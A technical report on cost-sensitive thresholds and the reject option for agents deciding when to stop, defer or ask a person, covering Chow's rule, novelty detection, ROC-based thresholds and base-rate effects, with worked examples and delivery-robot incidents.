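# Cost-sensitive thresholds and the reject option for agents that can stop or defer

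## Acting, stopping and asking: the decision and its costs

A reject option lets a classifier decline to answer. Research on it goes back to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. The system computes a number for each case, such as the probability that its answer is wrong, and withholds the answer when that number passes a threshold. The threshold is cost-sensitive when it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. An agent, meaning a system that acts in the world as well as labelling things, can use the same comparison to decide when to stop, slow down, hand over to a simpler controller or ask a person. Each of these is a fallback, and it takes time, money or somebody's attention even when the doubt was unfounded.

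Delivery robots already face this choice on city pavements. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a Coco Robotics robot hit a second shelter. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), the Serve robot had three internal sensors so that one would detect what another missed, but all three failed at once. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspects that the light caused the failure. Winter dirt and snow make shelter glass easy to detect, but a rainstorm can leave it transparent. Engineers call such situations edge cases. This report uses the broader term "novel state" for a situation unlike those the agent's designers built or trained it for, in which its reward or predictions may mislead it.

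Suppose the designers of such a robot wrote a reward (the number it maximises) that rises with progress towards the customer and falls with contact with any detected obstacle. This reward ranks routes sensibly on an ordinary pavement. But if no sensor detects the shelter's glass, the straight line through the shelter scores the same as open pavement, and the robot breaks the shelter while maximising its reward.

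### What a designed reward is evidence of

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalises this problem. In its example, an engineer, Alice, builds a navigation robot, Rob, and expects it to meet grass lawns and dirt paths. She trains a classifier to recognise those terrains and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass. Rob then meets lava. The classifier was never trained on lava, so it returns a meaningless label, the reward computed from that label is arbitrary, and Rob may drive into it.

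Their proposal is to treat Alice's reward as an observation about what she wanted, made with a particular environment in mind. Write r for the reward she designed and r* for the one she intended. The model assumes

P(r | r*) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the amount of *intended* reward that an agent collects on average in the *training* environment when it optimises r, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability distribution over r*. Now take the weight that r* puts on lava. The training environment has no lava, so every route through it touches lava zero times, and the lava weight multiplies zero. V comes out the same whether Alice would have punished lava, ignored it or paid for it. Unless lava's weight is tied to the other weights in advance, its distribution after the observation equals its distribution before. Alice's reward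 carries no information about lava at all.

A robot that is uncertain about the intended reward can maximise the expected reward, but this amounts to planning with the average of the possible rewards and ignores their spread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the route with the best worst-case result across them. Their training maps were grids of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the designed reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier's output. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer the intended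 reward from the classifier's output, which is a non-linear transformation of the raw readings and makes the inference harder.

One variant of the planner measures all rewards relative to the starting position. When the possible rewards differ enough, the robot stays where it is, so it needs no separate rule for stopping. A different reference point, the average of what the robot met in training, scored better in the paper's tests. The drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot avoids unfamiliar things in general, even good ones such as the paper's example of a giant pot of gold. The paper suggests that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by sometimes asking the designer questions.

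Later work starts from the same diagnosis but proposes different remedies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers had clear weather in mind. Its method has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, so that there are several observations to combine. This helps only with environments that somebody thought of. Learning the reward from human demonstrations has the same limitation. In an example from *GIFT* (2026), a reward trained on demonstrations with a paintbrush may give arbitrary values to states that contain molding clay, even if the clay plays the same part in the task.

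### Four outcomes and what they cost

The cost of a single decision depends on whether the state is familiar or novel, and on whether the agent acts or falls back.

| | Agent acts | Agent falls back |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | 0 | c (a false alarm) |
| Novel state | M (a miss) | c |

Acting well in a familiar state is the baseline and has zero cost. The fallback cost c is the same in both rows because an operator's minute costs the same whether or not the call was needed. The harm of a miss, M, is an expected loss, averaged over novel states where acting causes damage, such as broken glass, and those where it would have been harmless or even beneficial.

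The lower right-hand entry is optimistic because it assumes that the fallback always prevents the harm. In the second Chicago crash, according to Coco, a remote operator in dim light chose to steer around a shelter post and through the shelter. In September 2022, a Serve robot crossed police tape at a suspected shooting in Los Angeles, and the company told Gizmodo (*Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*) that the robot's human supervisor believed somebody was waving it through. Fallback reliability, q, is the probability that the fallback prevents the harm in a novel state, and the table sets q = 1.

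After the March crash, Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. In the terms of the table, the company now accepts a small c at every shelter, whether or not the glass is visible, to avoid an occasional M. Serve could do this because it had learned where the danger was. In a state that nobody has listed, the agent needs some general sign that the state is unfamiliar.

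### Scores, thresholds and odds

That sign is the novelty score, a number that a detector gives each state, with higher scores for less familiar states. The agent falls back when the score exceeds a threshold. For a given threshold, the false-alarm rate, α, is the share of familiar states that score above it, and the detection rate is the share of novel states that do. The base rate, π, is the share of all states that are novel, which depends on the environment and not on the detector.

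For example, suppose one decision in a thousand falls in a novel state (π = 0.001), each use of the fallback costs c = 1, and a miss costs M = 500. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 in familiar states and 2 in novel ones.

Two policies need no detector. An agent that never halts incurs a cost of M whenever the state is novel, an average of 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 per decision. One that always halts incurs a cost of 1 per decision. Never halting has the lower average cost, so a detector is worth using only if it brings the average below 0.5.

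Sliding the threshold up and down changes both rates together:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on this curve. Only a detector that separates the two score distributions further can improve the curve itself. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel state scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.92 here, compared with 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random.

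The curve doesn't show the base rate, which strongly affects what share of alarms are genuine. If 1,000 of a million states are novel and the threshold is 2, the detector flags 500 of the novel states and about 22,700 of the 999,000 familiar ones, so roughly one alarm in 46 is genuine.

For a single state the corresponding calculation is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds of novelty after the score = odds before × likelihood ratio.

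The prior odds of novelty are π/(1 − π), or 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observed score is in novel states than in familiar ones. For the two normal distributions in the example, it is exp(2s − 2) for a score of s. A score of 1 gives a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A score of 3 gives a ratio of about 55, which raises the probability of novelty from 0.1% to 5%. A score of 4, which only about 3 familiar states in 100,000 exceed, raises it to just 29%. An agent that waited until novelty was more likely than not would miss nearly every novel state. With M at 500 times c, the least-cost threshold is a much lower probability of novelty.

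The likelihood ratio also shows why a rare score need not be worrying. In familiar states, a score of −3 is as rare as a score of 3, but its likelihood ratio is about 0.0003, which is strong evidence of familiarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of distributions to show that describing familiar data well does not guarantee good detection. If a model fits the familiar data perfectly, a detector that flags whatever is improbable under it flags both tails. A model whose mean is moved towards minus infinity describes the familiar data terribly but ranks states in the best possible order. Computing the likelihood ratio also requires some idea of what novel states look like, which the example assumes but designers of real systems seldom have.

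### Ambiguity and novelty

An agent may have reason to refuse a familiar case as well as a novel one. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. In an ambiguous case, the system has plenty of relevant experience but still cannot classify the input reliably, because the features it measures fit two classes about equally well or its family of models is too simple to draw the true boundary. More data of the same kind would fix neither problem. For example, a delivery robot may have seen thousands of bin bags and thousands of sleeping dogs and still be unable to tell them apart at dusk. A novel case, such as the robot's first encounter with lava, is too unlike the training examples for the system's experience to apply. This can happen because a sensor broke, the world changed, someone built the input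 to deceive, or the training set never covered such cases.

Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. It pairs the new case with each possible label and computes the fraction of examples that are at least as strange as that pair. It keeps the label if the fraction exceeds a chosen level. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Classification with Reject Option* that, with two classes, a set with both labels is an ambiguity rejection and an empty set is a novelty rejection. Only a set with one label counts as an answer. The method sorts cases only as well as its measure of strangeness does, and a measure built on the classifier's own probabilities inherits their errors.

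A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top label, and it can be high even on inputs far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network built from units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. Almost any straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region and stays there. Within that region, each class's score changes at a constant rate along the line. If the rates differ between classes, a mild condition that ordinary training nearly ensures, the top class's lead grows without limit and confidence tends to 100%. A reject option based on confidence will therefore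 accept these inputs, and rescaling the probabilities does not help.

The theorem does not strictly cover images, because their pixel values are bounded, but measurements on images are consistent with it. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, for which every label it can give is wrong. Extra training against noise images cut its confidence on the house numbers to 26%, but confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training set, stayed at 76%.

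Li and colleagues attribute the problem to classifiers learning to tell known labels apart. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes the two animals. Uncertainty about which label fits differs from uncertainty about whether any label fits. They tested 14 image models with the threshold set so that 5% of familiar images raised an alarm, and detectors based on label uncertainty missed over 60% of novel images on average. The detector in the numerical example misses 36% at the same false-alarm rate, so the example, if anything, understates the problem. Detection improves slowly as models get larger. On a hard test set, even the largest model they examined left more than 5% error that no method using its features could remove. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 detection methods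 on 56 models, still takes confident errors on unfamiliar inputs as its starting point.

In some newer systems, confidence does fall on inputs far from the data, but that is not enough to tell an agent when to stop. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied models that classify rows of a table by consulting labelled examples supplied with each query. In a marketplace, for example, a listing from a new seller in a known product category is harmless, while a listing in an unknown category needs a halt. On one dataset, the median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.76 for an unknown class, and 0.51 for known classes from new sources. An agent that halted at low confidence would therefore stop for the harmless new sources before it stopped for the unknown class, which it could not classify correctly. As a detector of the unknown class, confidence had an area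 under the ROC curve of 0.18, far worse than guessing. Distance from the supplied examples reached 0.87 on the same data, though it also raised false alarms on the new sources.

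## Chow's rule for refusing uncertain cases

In 1957, Chow was at the Burroughs Corporation, working on machines that read cheques. A read head turned numerals printed in magnetic ink into an electrical signal, but worn printing and electrical noise could distort the signal and make one numeral resemble another. Chow derived the refusal rule with the lowest expected cost, rather than relying on a rule of thumb such as refusing any character whose second-best match came too close to the best. By 1970 he was at IBM and had worked out how errors fall as refusals rise. Agrawala (1977) reprints the 1957 and 1970 papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

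### Comparing costs case by case

Suppose a system must give each case one of K labels, and it knows the probability of every label given what it has measured. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and a refusal costs d. Let p be the highest of the K probabilities. If the system answers at all, it should give the label with probability p, since any other label is more likely to be wrong. That answer has an expected cost of 1 − p, while a refusal costs d for certain. The system should therefore

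refuse when p < 1 − d.

Taking the cheaper option in every case also gives the lowest average cost, provided that the decision in one case doesn't change the costs in another. (That condition fails when many agents queue for the same helper.)

If an agent's error has a loss of 20 and asking a person has a loss of 1, then d = 1/20 and the agent asks whenever its confidence is below 95%.

| Confidence | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | Cheaper option |
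|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 | 1 | act |
| 97% | 0.6 | 1 | act |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | ask |
| 60% | 8 | 1 | ask |

Acting in all four cases costs 10.8 in expectation and asking in all four costs 4. Chow's rule costs 2.8.

Right answers may have a value of their own. Write W_c, W_e and W_r for the costs of a correct answer, an error and a refusal. Acting then costs p·W_c + (1 − p)·W_e in expectation, and comparing this with W_r gives the same rule with

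d = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

Suppose that a correct action earns the agent's owner 5, so that W_c = −5, while an error still costs 20 and asking still costs 1. If asking means abandoning the task, d = 6/25 and the agent should ask only when its confidence is below 76%. If the person asked completes the task, the owner still earns the 5, so W_r = −4 and d = 1/25, and the agent should ask when its confidence is below 96%. The right threshold depends heavily on what happens after the agent asks, which is easy to leave out of the calculation.

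The system should always answer when d, the cost of refusing, is above 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of labels. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is at least 1/K, and a guess at the most likely label is wrong with probability at most 1 − 1/K. The limit is half the cost of an error with two labels and nine tenths of it with ten numerals.

The same comparison works when some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any loss function, which is to refuse when the expected loss of the best answer exceeds the cost of refusing. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for whatever answer a given model would produce, even if it isn't the best one, so an engineer can apply the rule to an existing model without retraining. Both versions require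 the true label probabilities to calculate the expected loss.

### How errors fall as refusals rise

Suppose the system refuses a case when the probability of error, 1 − p, is above a threshold t. The least-cost setting is t = d, but an engineer may want to know how other settings would perform. Let R be the share of all cases that the system refuses and E the share of all cases that it answers wrongly.

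Now lower the threshold slightly, from t to t − Δ. The system refuses some cases that it would have answered before, and in each of them its probability of error lay between t − Δ and t. If these cases are a share ΔR of the total, refusing them removes errors amounting to between (t − Δ)·ΔR and t·ΔR. As Δ shrinks, the two limits meet, and

dE/dR = −t.

At t = 0.05, twenty further refusals prevent one error and withhold nineteen correct answers. With the costs above, those refusals cost 20 in total, the same as one error, so this threshold has the lowest cost.

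One of Chow's 1970 examples has two equally common labels whose measurements follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The table shows the results when the means are two standard deviations apart.

| Threshold t | Confidence required | Cases refused | Cases answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 15.9% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 9.8% | 11.5% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 33.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 52.1% | 1.8% |
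| 0.05 | 95% | 67.5% | 0.7% |

The first refusals remove the most errors. Refusing 9.8% of cases removes 4.4 percentage points of error, or nearly one error for every two refusals. Removing the last errors requires refusing most cases, and raising the refusal rate from 52.1% to 67.5% removes only 1.1 points, or about one error for every fourteen additional refusals.

Two limits follow from the same reasoning. Every case the system answers has an error probability of at most t, so on average at most a share t of its answers are wrong. In the last row of the table, about 2% of the answers are wrong, well within the 5% limit. The second limit is on the share of cases refused. Every refused case would have had an error probability of at least t, so the refused share times t cannot exceed the error rate of the same system without refusals. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff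 Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) derives this bound. For example, an agent that errs in 1% of cases when it never asks will ask in at most 20% of them at a 95% confidence threshold. The bound is uninformative for a poor classifier such as the one in the table, where it exceeds 100% at that threshold.

The trade-off between errors and refusals can change abruptly. In another of Chow's examples, two labels are equally common, and each produces measurements spread evenly over its own range, with the two ranges partly overlapping. The overlap contains 37.5% of all cases, and in each of these the best answer has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The system should refuse all of them if a refusal costs less than a third as much as an error, and none if it costs more. A small revision to the estimated cost of a refusal can therefore raise the refusal rate from zero to 37.5% and lower the error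 rate from 12.5% to zero.

### Estimating errors without labels

Adding up the small steps from a threshold of zero, where the system makes no errors, gives the error rate at any threshold t:

E(t) = ∫₀ᵗ R(s) ds − t·R(t).

The right-hand side contains only refusal rates, so an engineer can run the system on unlabelled cases, count the refusals at each threshold up to t and calculate how many of the remaining answers are wrong, without knowing which. Chow saw this as a way to save work, because somebody has to inspect the cases to find errors, whereas the machine can count its own refusals. An equivalent method is to add up 1 − p over the answered cases. If a system answers 1,000 cases with an average confidence of 98%, it should have made about 20 mistakes.

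All this assumes that the stated probabilities are correct for these cases. The calculation would have given an error rate of 20% for the house numbers that Hein and colleagues showed their image network, but every answer was wrong.

Chow suggested a way to test the assumed probabilities. The engineer labels a sample, measures the actual error rate at each refusal rate, and compares the resulting curve with the one calculated from those probabilities. A gap between the curves means that the probability model is wrong. The test needs far fewer labels than checking every answer would, but it covers only the kinds of case in the sample.

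### When some errors cost more than others

Chow's 1957 paper already allowed for some errors being worse than others. He noted that reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The general rule is to use the probabilities of all the labels to calculate the expected loss of each possible answer, then choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, or refuse if the loss from refusing is lower. Chow drew this as a circuit with one channel for each character, another for refusal, and a comparison stage that picks the channel with the lowest output.

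The delivery robot cannot tell bin bags from sleeping dogs at dusk. Suppose that treating a dog as a bag costs 100, treating a bag as a dog costs 4 because of the detour, and asking an operator costs 1. If the probability of a dog is p, the expected costs of treating the object as a bag, treating it as a dog and asking are 100p, 4(1 − p) and 1. The robot should treat the object as a bag when p is below 1%, treat it as a dog when p is above 75%, and ask in between. It therefore needs 99% confidence to treat the object as a bag but only 75% to treat it as a dog. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives such pairs of thresholds from a general table of costs.

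The highest cost at which refusal is worthwhile also changes. The robot is worst off when the two answers have equal expected costs, at p = 4/104, where each costs about 3.85. If an operator's time costs more than that, the robot should never ask, and should treat every object as a dog unless the probability of a dog is below about 4%.

### When the probabilities are wrong

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so engineers estimate them from data and put the estimates into Chow's formula. Statisticians call the result a plug-in rule. For a given answer, an estimation error matters only if it puts the case on the wrong side of the threshold. If the answer has a 93% chance of being right and the agent estimates 96%, it acts at an expected cost of 1.4 instead of asking at a cost of 1, so the error adds 0.4. If the true chance is 60%, the error adds 7. In general, the extra cost is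 at most the estimation error multiplied by the cost of a wrong answer. In 2006, Radu Herbei and Marten Wegkamp analysed plug-in rules for two labels and showed that how fast the extra cost shrinks with more data depends on the accuracy of the estimates and on how many cases lie close to the thresholds.

Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, so a system doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a refusal cost of 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. The paper uses this to learn the decision without estimating the probabilities. Franc, Prusa and Voracek likewise need only a score that ranks cases by expected loss. If a system overstates its confidence everywhere but ranks its cases correctly, the engineer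 can correct for this by moving the threshold.

A single threshold fails when the errors in the estimated probabilities differ between classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) illustrates this with two overlapping classes. Near the overlap, the estimated probability is too high for the first class and too low for the second. The system therefore answers "first class" in some cases it should refuse, and refuses some cases it should answer "second class". Raising the threshold corrects the first mistake but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse. Using a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second corrects both.

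Their method therefore gives every class its own threshold. They report a proof that, for any refusal rate, some set of class-specific thresholds is at least as accurate as a single threshold. This is expected, since setting all the thresholds to the same value reproduces Chow's rule. They look for better values with a search that may not find the best combination. It starts with no refusals and raises the thresholds in steps, each time choosing the change that adds the most accuracy per extra refusal, until it reaches a cap on the refusal rate.

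Fumera and colleagues tested this on images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using 5,124 pixels for training and 5,820 for testing. Each pixel had six optical and nine radar measurements and belonged to one of five classes (sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots). One classifier compared each pixel with its 21 nearest neighbours in the training set, and the other was a small neural network. At every refusal rate up to 20%, the nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate with class-specific thresholds than with a single threshold, and the results for the neural network were similar. The researchers plotted these gains but did not state their size. They also chose the thresholds on the test pixels, which favours five adjustable thresholds over one. The experiment therefore shows that better thresholds existed for those pixels, but thresholds chosen in advance might not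 do as well on new ones.

For two classes, Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, takes the thresholds from the ROC curve instead. The classifier has to supply only a score that tends to be higher for positive cases, such as patients with a disease. The system answers "positive" above an upper threshold, "negative" below a lower one, and refuses in between. Raising the upper threshold turns some positive answers into refusals, which prevents false positives but also gives up true ones. The slope of the ROC curve shows how many true positives the system gives up for each false one it avoids, as proportions of their classes. The best upper threshold is where that slope equals

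[share of negatives × (cost of a false positive − cost of refusal)] / [share of positives × (gain from a true positive + cost of refusal)].

A similar condition fixes the lower threshold. If the lower threshold is above the upper one, refusal isn't worthwhile. The ROC curve's slope at a given score is the likelihood ratio of that score, so when the scores are true probabilities, these thresholds agree with the ones derived from costs. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (Santos-Pereira and Pires, 2005) connects Tortorella's method with a generalised form of Chow's rule. With Tortorella's method, unlike Chow's rule, the engineer measures the curve on labelled cases and doesn't have to trust the classifier's probabilities.

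Tortorella tried the method on medical records of 768 women of Pima heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes. A small neural network was trained on 80% of the records, and the rest were divided between drawing the ROC curve and testing. Refusal was worthwhile under only three of the seven sets of costs. In one of the other four, a missed case of diabetes cost 50 and a false positive cost 25, while correctly detecting diabetes gained 50 and correctly ruling it out gained 25. A refusal cost 12.5. Even for the most ambiguous patient, the better answer had an expected value of zero, so answering was always better than refusing.

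The three settings where refusal was worthwhile had the same gains and refusal cost but higher error costs. In each, a false positive cost half as much as a missed case. The table gives the utility, which is average gains minus costs.

| Cost of a missed case | Refused (diabetic / healthy) | Utility without refusal | With refusal, as published | With refusal, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% / 18% | 9.2 | 16.1 | 5.0 |
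| 200 | 49% / 49% | −7.2 | −4.0 | −3.9 |
| 400 | 70% / 57% | −40.0 | −26.1 | −10.7 |

The published columns are not comparable. The figures without refusal weight diabetic and healthy patients by their shares of the data, as Tortorella's formula requires. The figures with refusal match the published error rates only if the two groups are added without weights. With the weights applied, as in the last column, refusal lowered the utility in the first setting and raised it in the other two. The loss may be due to chance, since the ROC curve and the test used only about 154 patients in total. In the last setting, refusing every patient would have scored −12.5, so most of the improvement came from answering less often, and little came from choosing well which patients to answer for.

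Tortorella (2005), in *A ROC-based Reject Rule for Dichotomizers*, reports that the rule was effective on several data sets and with different kinds of classifier. Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, find Chow's rule inappropriate when the probability estimates are unreliable. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) also cites studies in which ROC thresholds did better on real data. These findings are consistent with Chow's derivation, which assumes exact probabilities, but they mean that an engineer with a few hundred labelled cases should use them to set the thresholds and check the result on other cases. The same applies to language models whose stated confidence is inaccurate.

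### Confident answers in unfamiliar cases

Chow's rule can identify cases that are ambiguous between known labels, but not cases that belong to none of them, and better thresholds don't fix this. The rule only compares the known labels with one another, and their probabilities add up to 1 even if the measurement is very improbable under all of them.

Suppose the two normal distributions from the earlier table have means of 0 and 2. At a 95% confidence threshold, the system refuses measurements between about −0.5 and 2.5 and answers all others. A measurement of 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearer mean, so neither distribution is a plausible source. The system still answers with near certainty, because the odds in favour of the second label are exp(18), or about 66 million to one. Raising the penalty for errors barely helps. If it were 2,000 times the penalty for a refusal, the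 system would refuse measurements between −2.8 and 4.8 but still answer at 10.

In his proofs in both papers, Chow assumes that at least one known character could have produced any given measurement, and he excludes any measurement for which this is false. That was reasonable for a cheque reader, whose designers knew the full set of printed symbols. For an agent in a novel state, the comparison also has to include the cost of acting on an input from outside the known classes. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proposes models that include this cost.

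## The least-cost threshold for flagging a novel state

Chow's comparison can cover novelty once acting in a novel state has a price. Suppose that, given a state's novelty score, the probability that the state is novel is p. Acting then costs M with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is pM. The fallback costs c either way. The agent should therefore fall back when

p > c/M.

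With c = 1 and M = 500, it should stop whenever the chance of novelty is above 0.2%.

To use this rule, an engineer has to turn it into a threshold on the score. A probability of c/M is the same as odds of c to M − c, and Bayes' rule gives the odds after the score as π/(1 − π) times the likelihood ratio. The agent should therefore fall back when

likelihood ratio > c(1 − π) / (π(M − c)).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.999/0.499, or about 2.0. The likelihood ratio exp(2s − 2) reaches that value at a score of 1.35. With that threshold, the detector flags 8.9% of familiar states and 74% of novel ones. A million decisions include about 88,900 false alarms and 743 genuine alarms, which cost 1 each, and 257 misses, which cost 500 each. The average cost is 0.218 per decision, compared with 0.5 for an agent that never halts.

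Since the likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point from this setting raises the detection rate by about two. Over a million decisions, that adds 9,990 false alarms and prevents 20 misses. The false alarms cost 9,990 and the prevented misses save 20 × 499 = 9,980, so the change doesn't lower the total cost. A better score could lower it, but no score can do better than the likelihood ratio, which, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes, has the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate.

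### Why nearly all the alarms can be false

At the least-cost threshold, more than 99% of alarms are false. The table shows what happens at other settings.

| Threshold | Detection rate | Genuine alarms | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 1 in 512 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1 in 189 | 0.239 |
| 1.35 | 74.3% | 1 in 121 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 in 46 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 15.9% | 1 in 10 | 0.422 |
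| 4.18 | 1.5% | 1 in 2 | 0.493 |

With the threshold at 1.35, the agent raises about 120 false alarms for each genuine one. The false alarms cost 120 in total, and the genuine alarm saves 499. For at least half the alarms to be genuine, the threshold would have to be raised to 4.18. The agent would then miss 98.5% of novel states and do barely better than one with no detector.

The share of false alarms is a poor test of a threshold because it does not account for M. It is also an average over all alarms, whereas a small change in the threshold affects only the states that score close to it. At a score of 1.35, one state in 500 is novel, which is exactly the rate at which halting and continuing have the same expected loss. States with higher scores are more often novel, so the average over all alarms is one in 121.

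The share of alarms that are genuine also depends heavily on the base rate, even when the detector stays the same. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to hijack an AI system by hiding instructions in text it will read. The better of its two fine-tuned detectors ranks attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly. When one input in ten is an attack, 89% of its alarms are genuine, but at the running example's base rate of one in a thousand, only 7% are. That is about 13 false alarms for each attack caught, so the detector is still worth running if a successful attack does more harm than about 14 needless blocks. False alarms are more common on harmless inputs that resemble attacks, such as questions about security. On these inputs, every threshold that caught at least half the attacks had a false-alarm rate of at least 15.5%.

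*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several detectors, on a stream in which 1% of images are synthetic. About 57% of the single detector's alarms would be genuine, but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. These figures imply that the ensemble catches about 6% more synthetic images, with roughly a hundred extra false alarms for each additional one. The single detector is the better choice for a site that only labels images, while the ensemble might be better where one missed forgery does great damage. The paper advises users to derive thresholds from their own base rate, but they also need to include their own costs for misses and false alarms.

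Benchmarks usually fix an operating point instead of finding the least-cost threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests novelty detectors for agents that learn by trial and reward, reports the false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate. For eight of its nine kinds of anomaly, this measure and the area under the ROC curve selected the same detector, so the convention seems adequate for ranking detectors, but it would be a bad way to set a threshold. In the running example, 95% detection requires a threshold of 0.36 and a false-alarm rate of 36%, which raises the cost to 0.387 per decision.

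### When people have to believe the alarm

The best-known argument for keeping false alarms extremely rare comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considers a small site with a few dozen users, one security officer, and computers that write a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records show signs of an intrusion. Even if the detector catches all of these, its false-alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine. The detection rate matters much less. If it falls from 100% to 70% while the false-alarm rate stays at 1 in 100,000, the genuine share drops only from two thirds to 58%.

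Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of intrusion detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Those that flagged unusual behaviour, which most resemble novelty detectors, were among the worst. Some detectors that matched the signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement, but in one large evaluation their detection rates fell sharply on previously unseen attacks.

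His target depends on his estimate of how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on how security officers respond to false alarms and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. From these he concluded that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. He also describes his base rates as subjective. The calculation is sound for the figures he chose, but the 1-in-100,000 requirement is only as reliable as those figures and that estimate.

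The least-cost rule would allow far more alarms at the same site. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms and, at best, 2 genuine ones. Investigating them all is worthwhile if an intrusion costs more than about 51 times as much as an investigation, which is plausible for a serious break-in. Axelsson would reply that the officer will not investigate them all. In this report's terms, fallback reliability q falls as false alarms accumulate, and the least-cost rule derived here assumes q = 1.

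The objection therefore applies to fallbacks that depend on somebody taking the alarm seriously. A delivery robot that automatically slows down near a suspicious surface does so just as reliably after a thousand false alarms, so the share of genuine alarms matters only because false ones lose time. If the robot calls an operator instead, that share also affects what the operator does.

### One rule for ambiguity and novelty

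The running example treats acting in a familiar state as free, but agents make mistakes there too. The cost-based model that Franc and colleagues proposed in 2023 covers both kinds of risk. Let r be the expected loss from the agent's best action if the state is familiar, and let g be the likelihood ratio of what the agent observes. Given that observation, the familiar and novel possibilities have relative weights of 1 − π and πg. On the same scale, the expected costs are

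acting: (1 − π)r + πgM

falling back: (1 − π)c + πgc.

Subtracting πgc from both and dividing by 1 − π gives the rule. The agent should fall back when

r + (M − c) · π/(1 − π) · g > c.

Franc and colleagues' theorem has separate costs for refusing a familiar case, answering a novel one and refusing a novel one. Here those costs are c, M and c, respectively. If refusing a novel case had a different cost, it would replace the c inside the bracket, and the c on the right would stay the same.

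The rule becomes Chow's when novel states never occur (π = 0), and it reduces to the likelihood-ratio threshold above when the agent makes no mistakes in familiar states (r = 0). *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the same form of rule from a limit on the share of cases refused.

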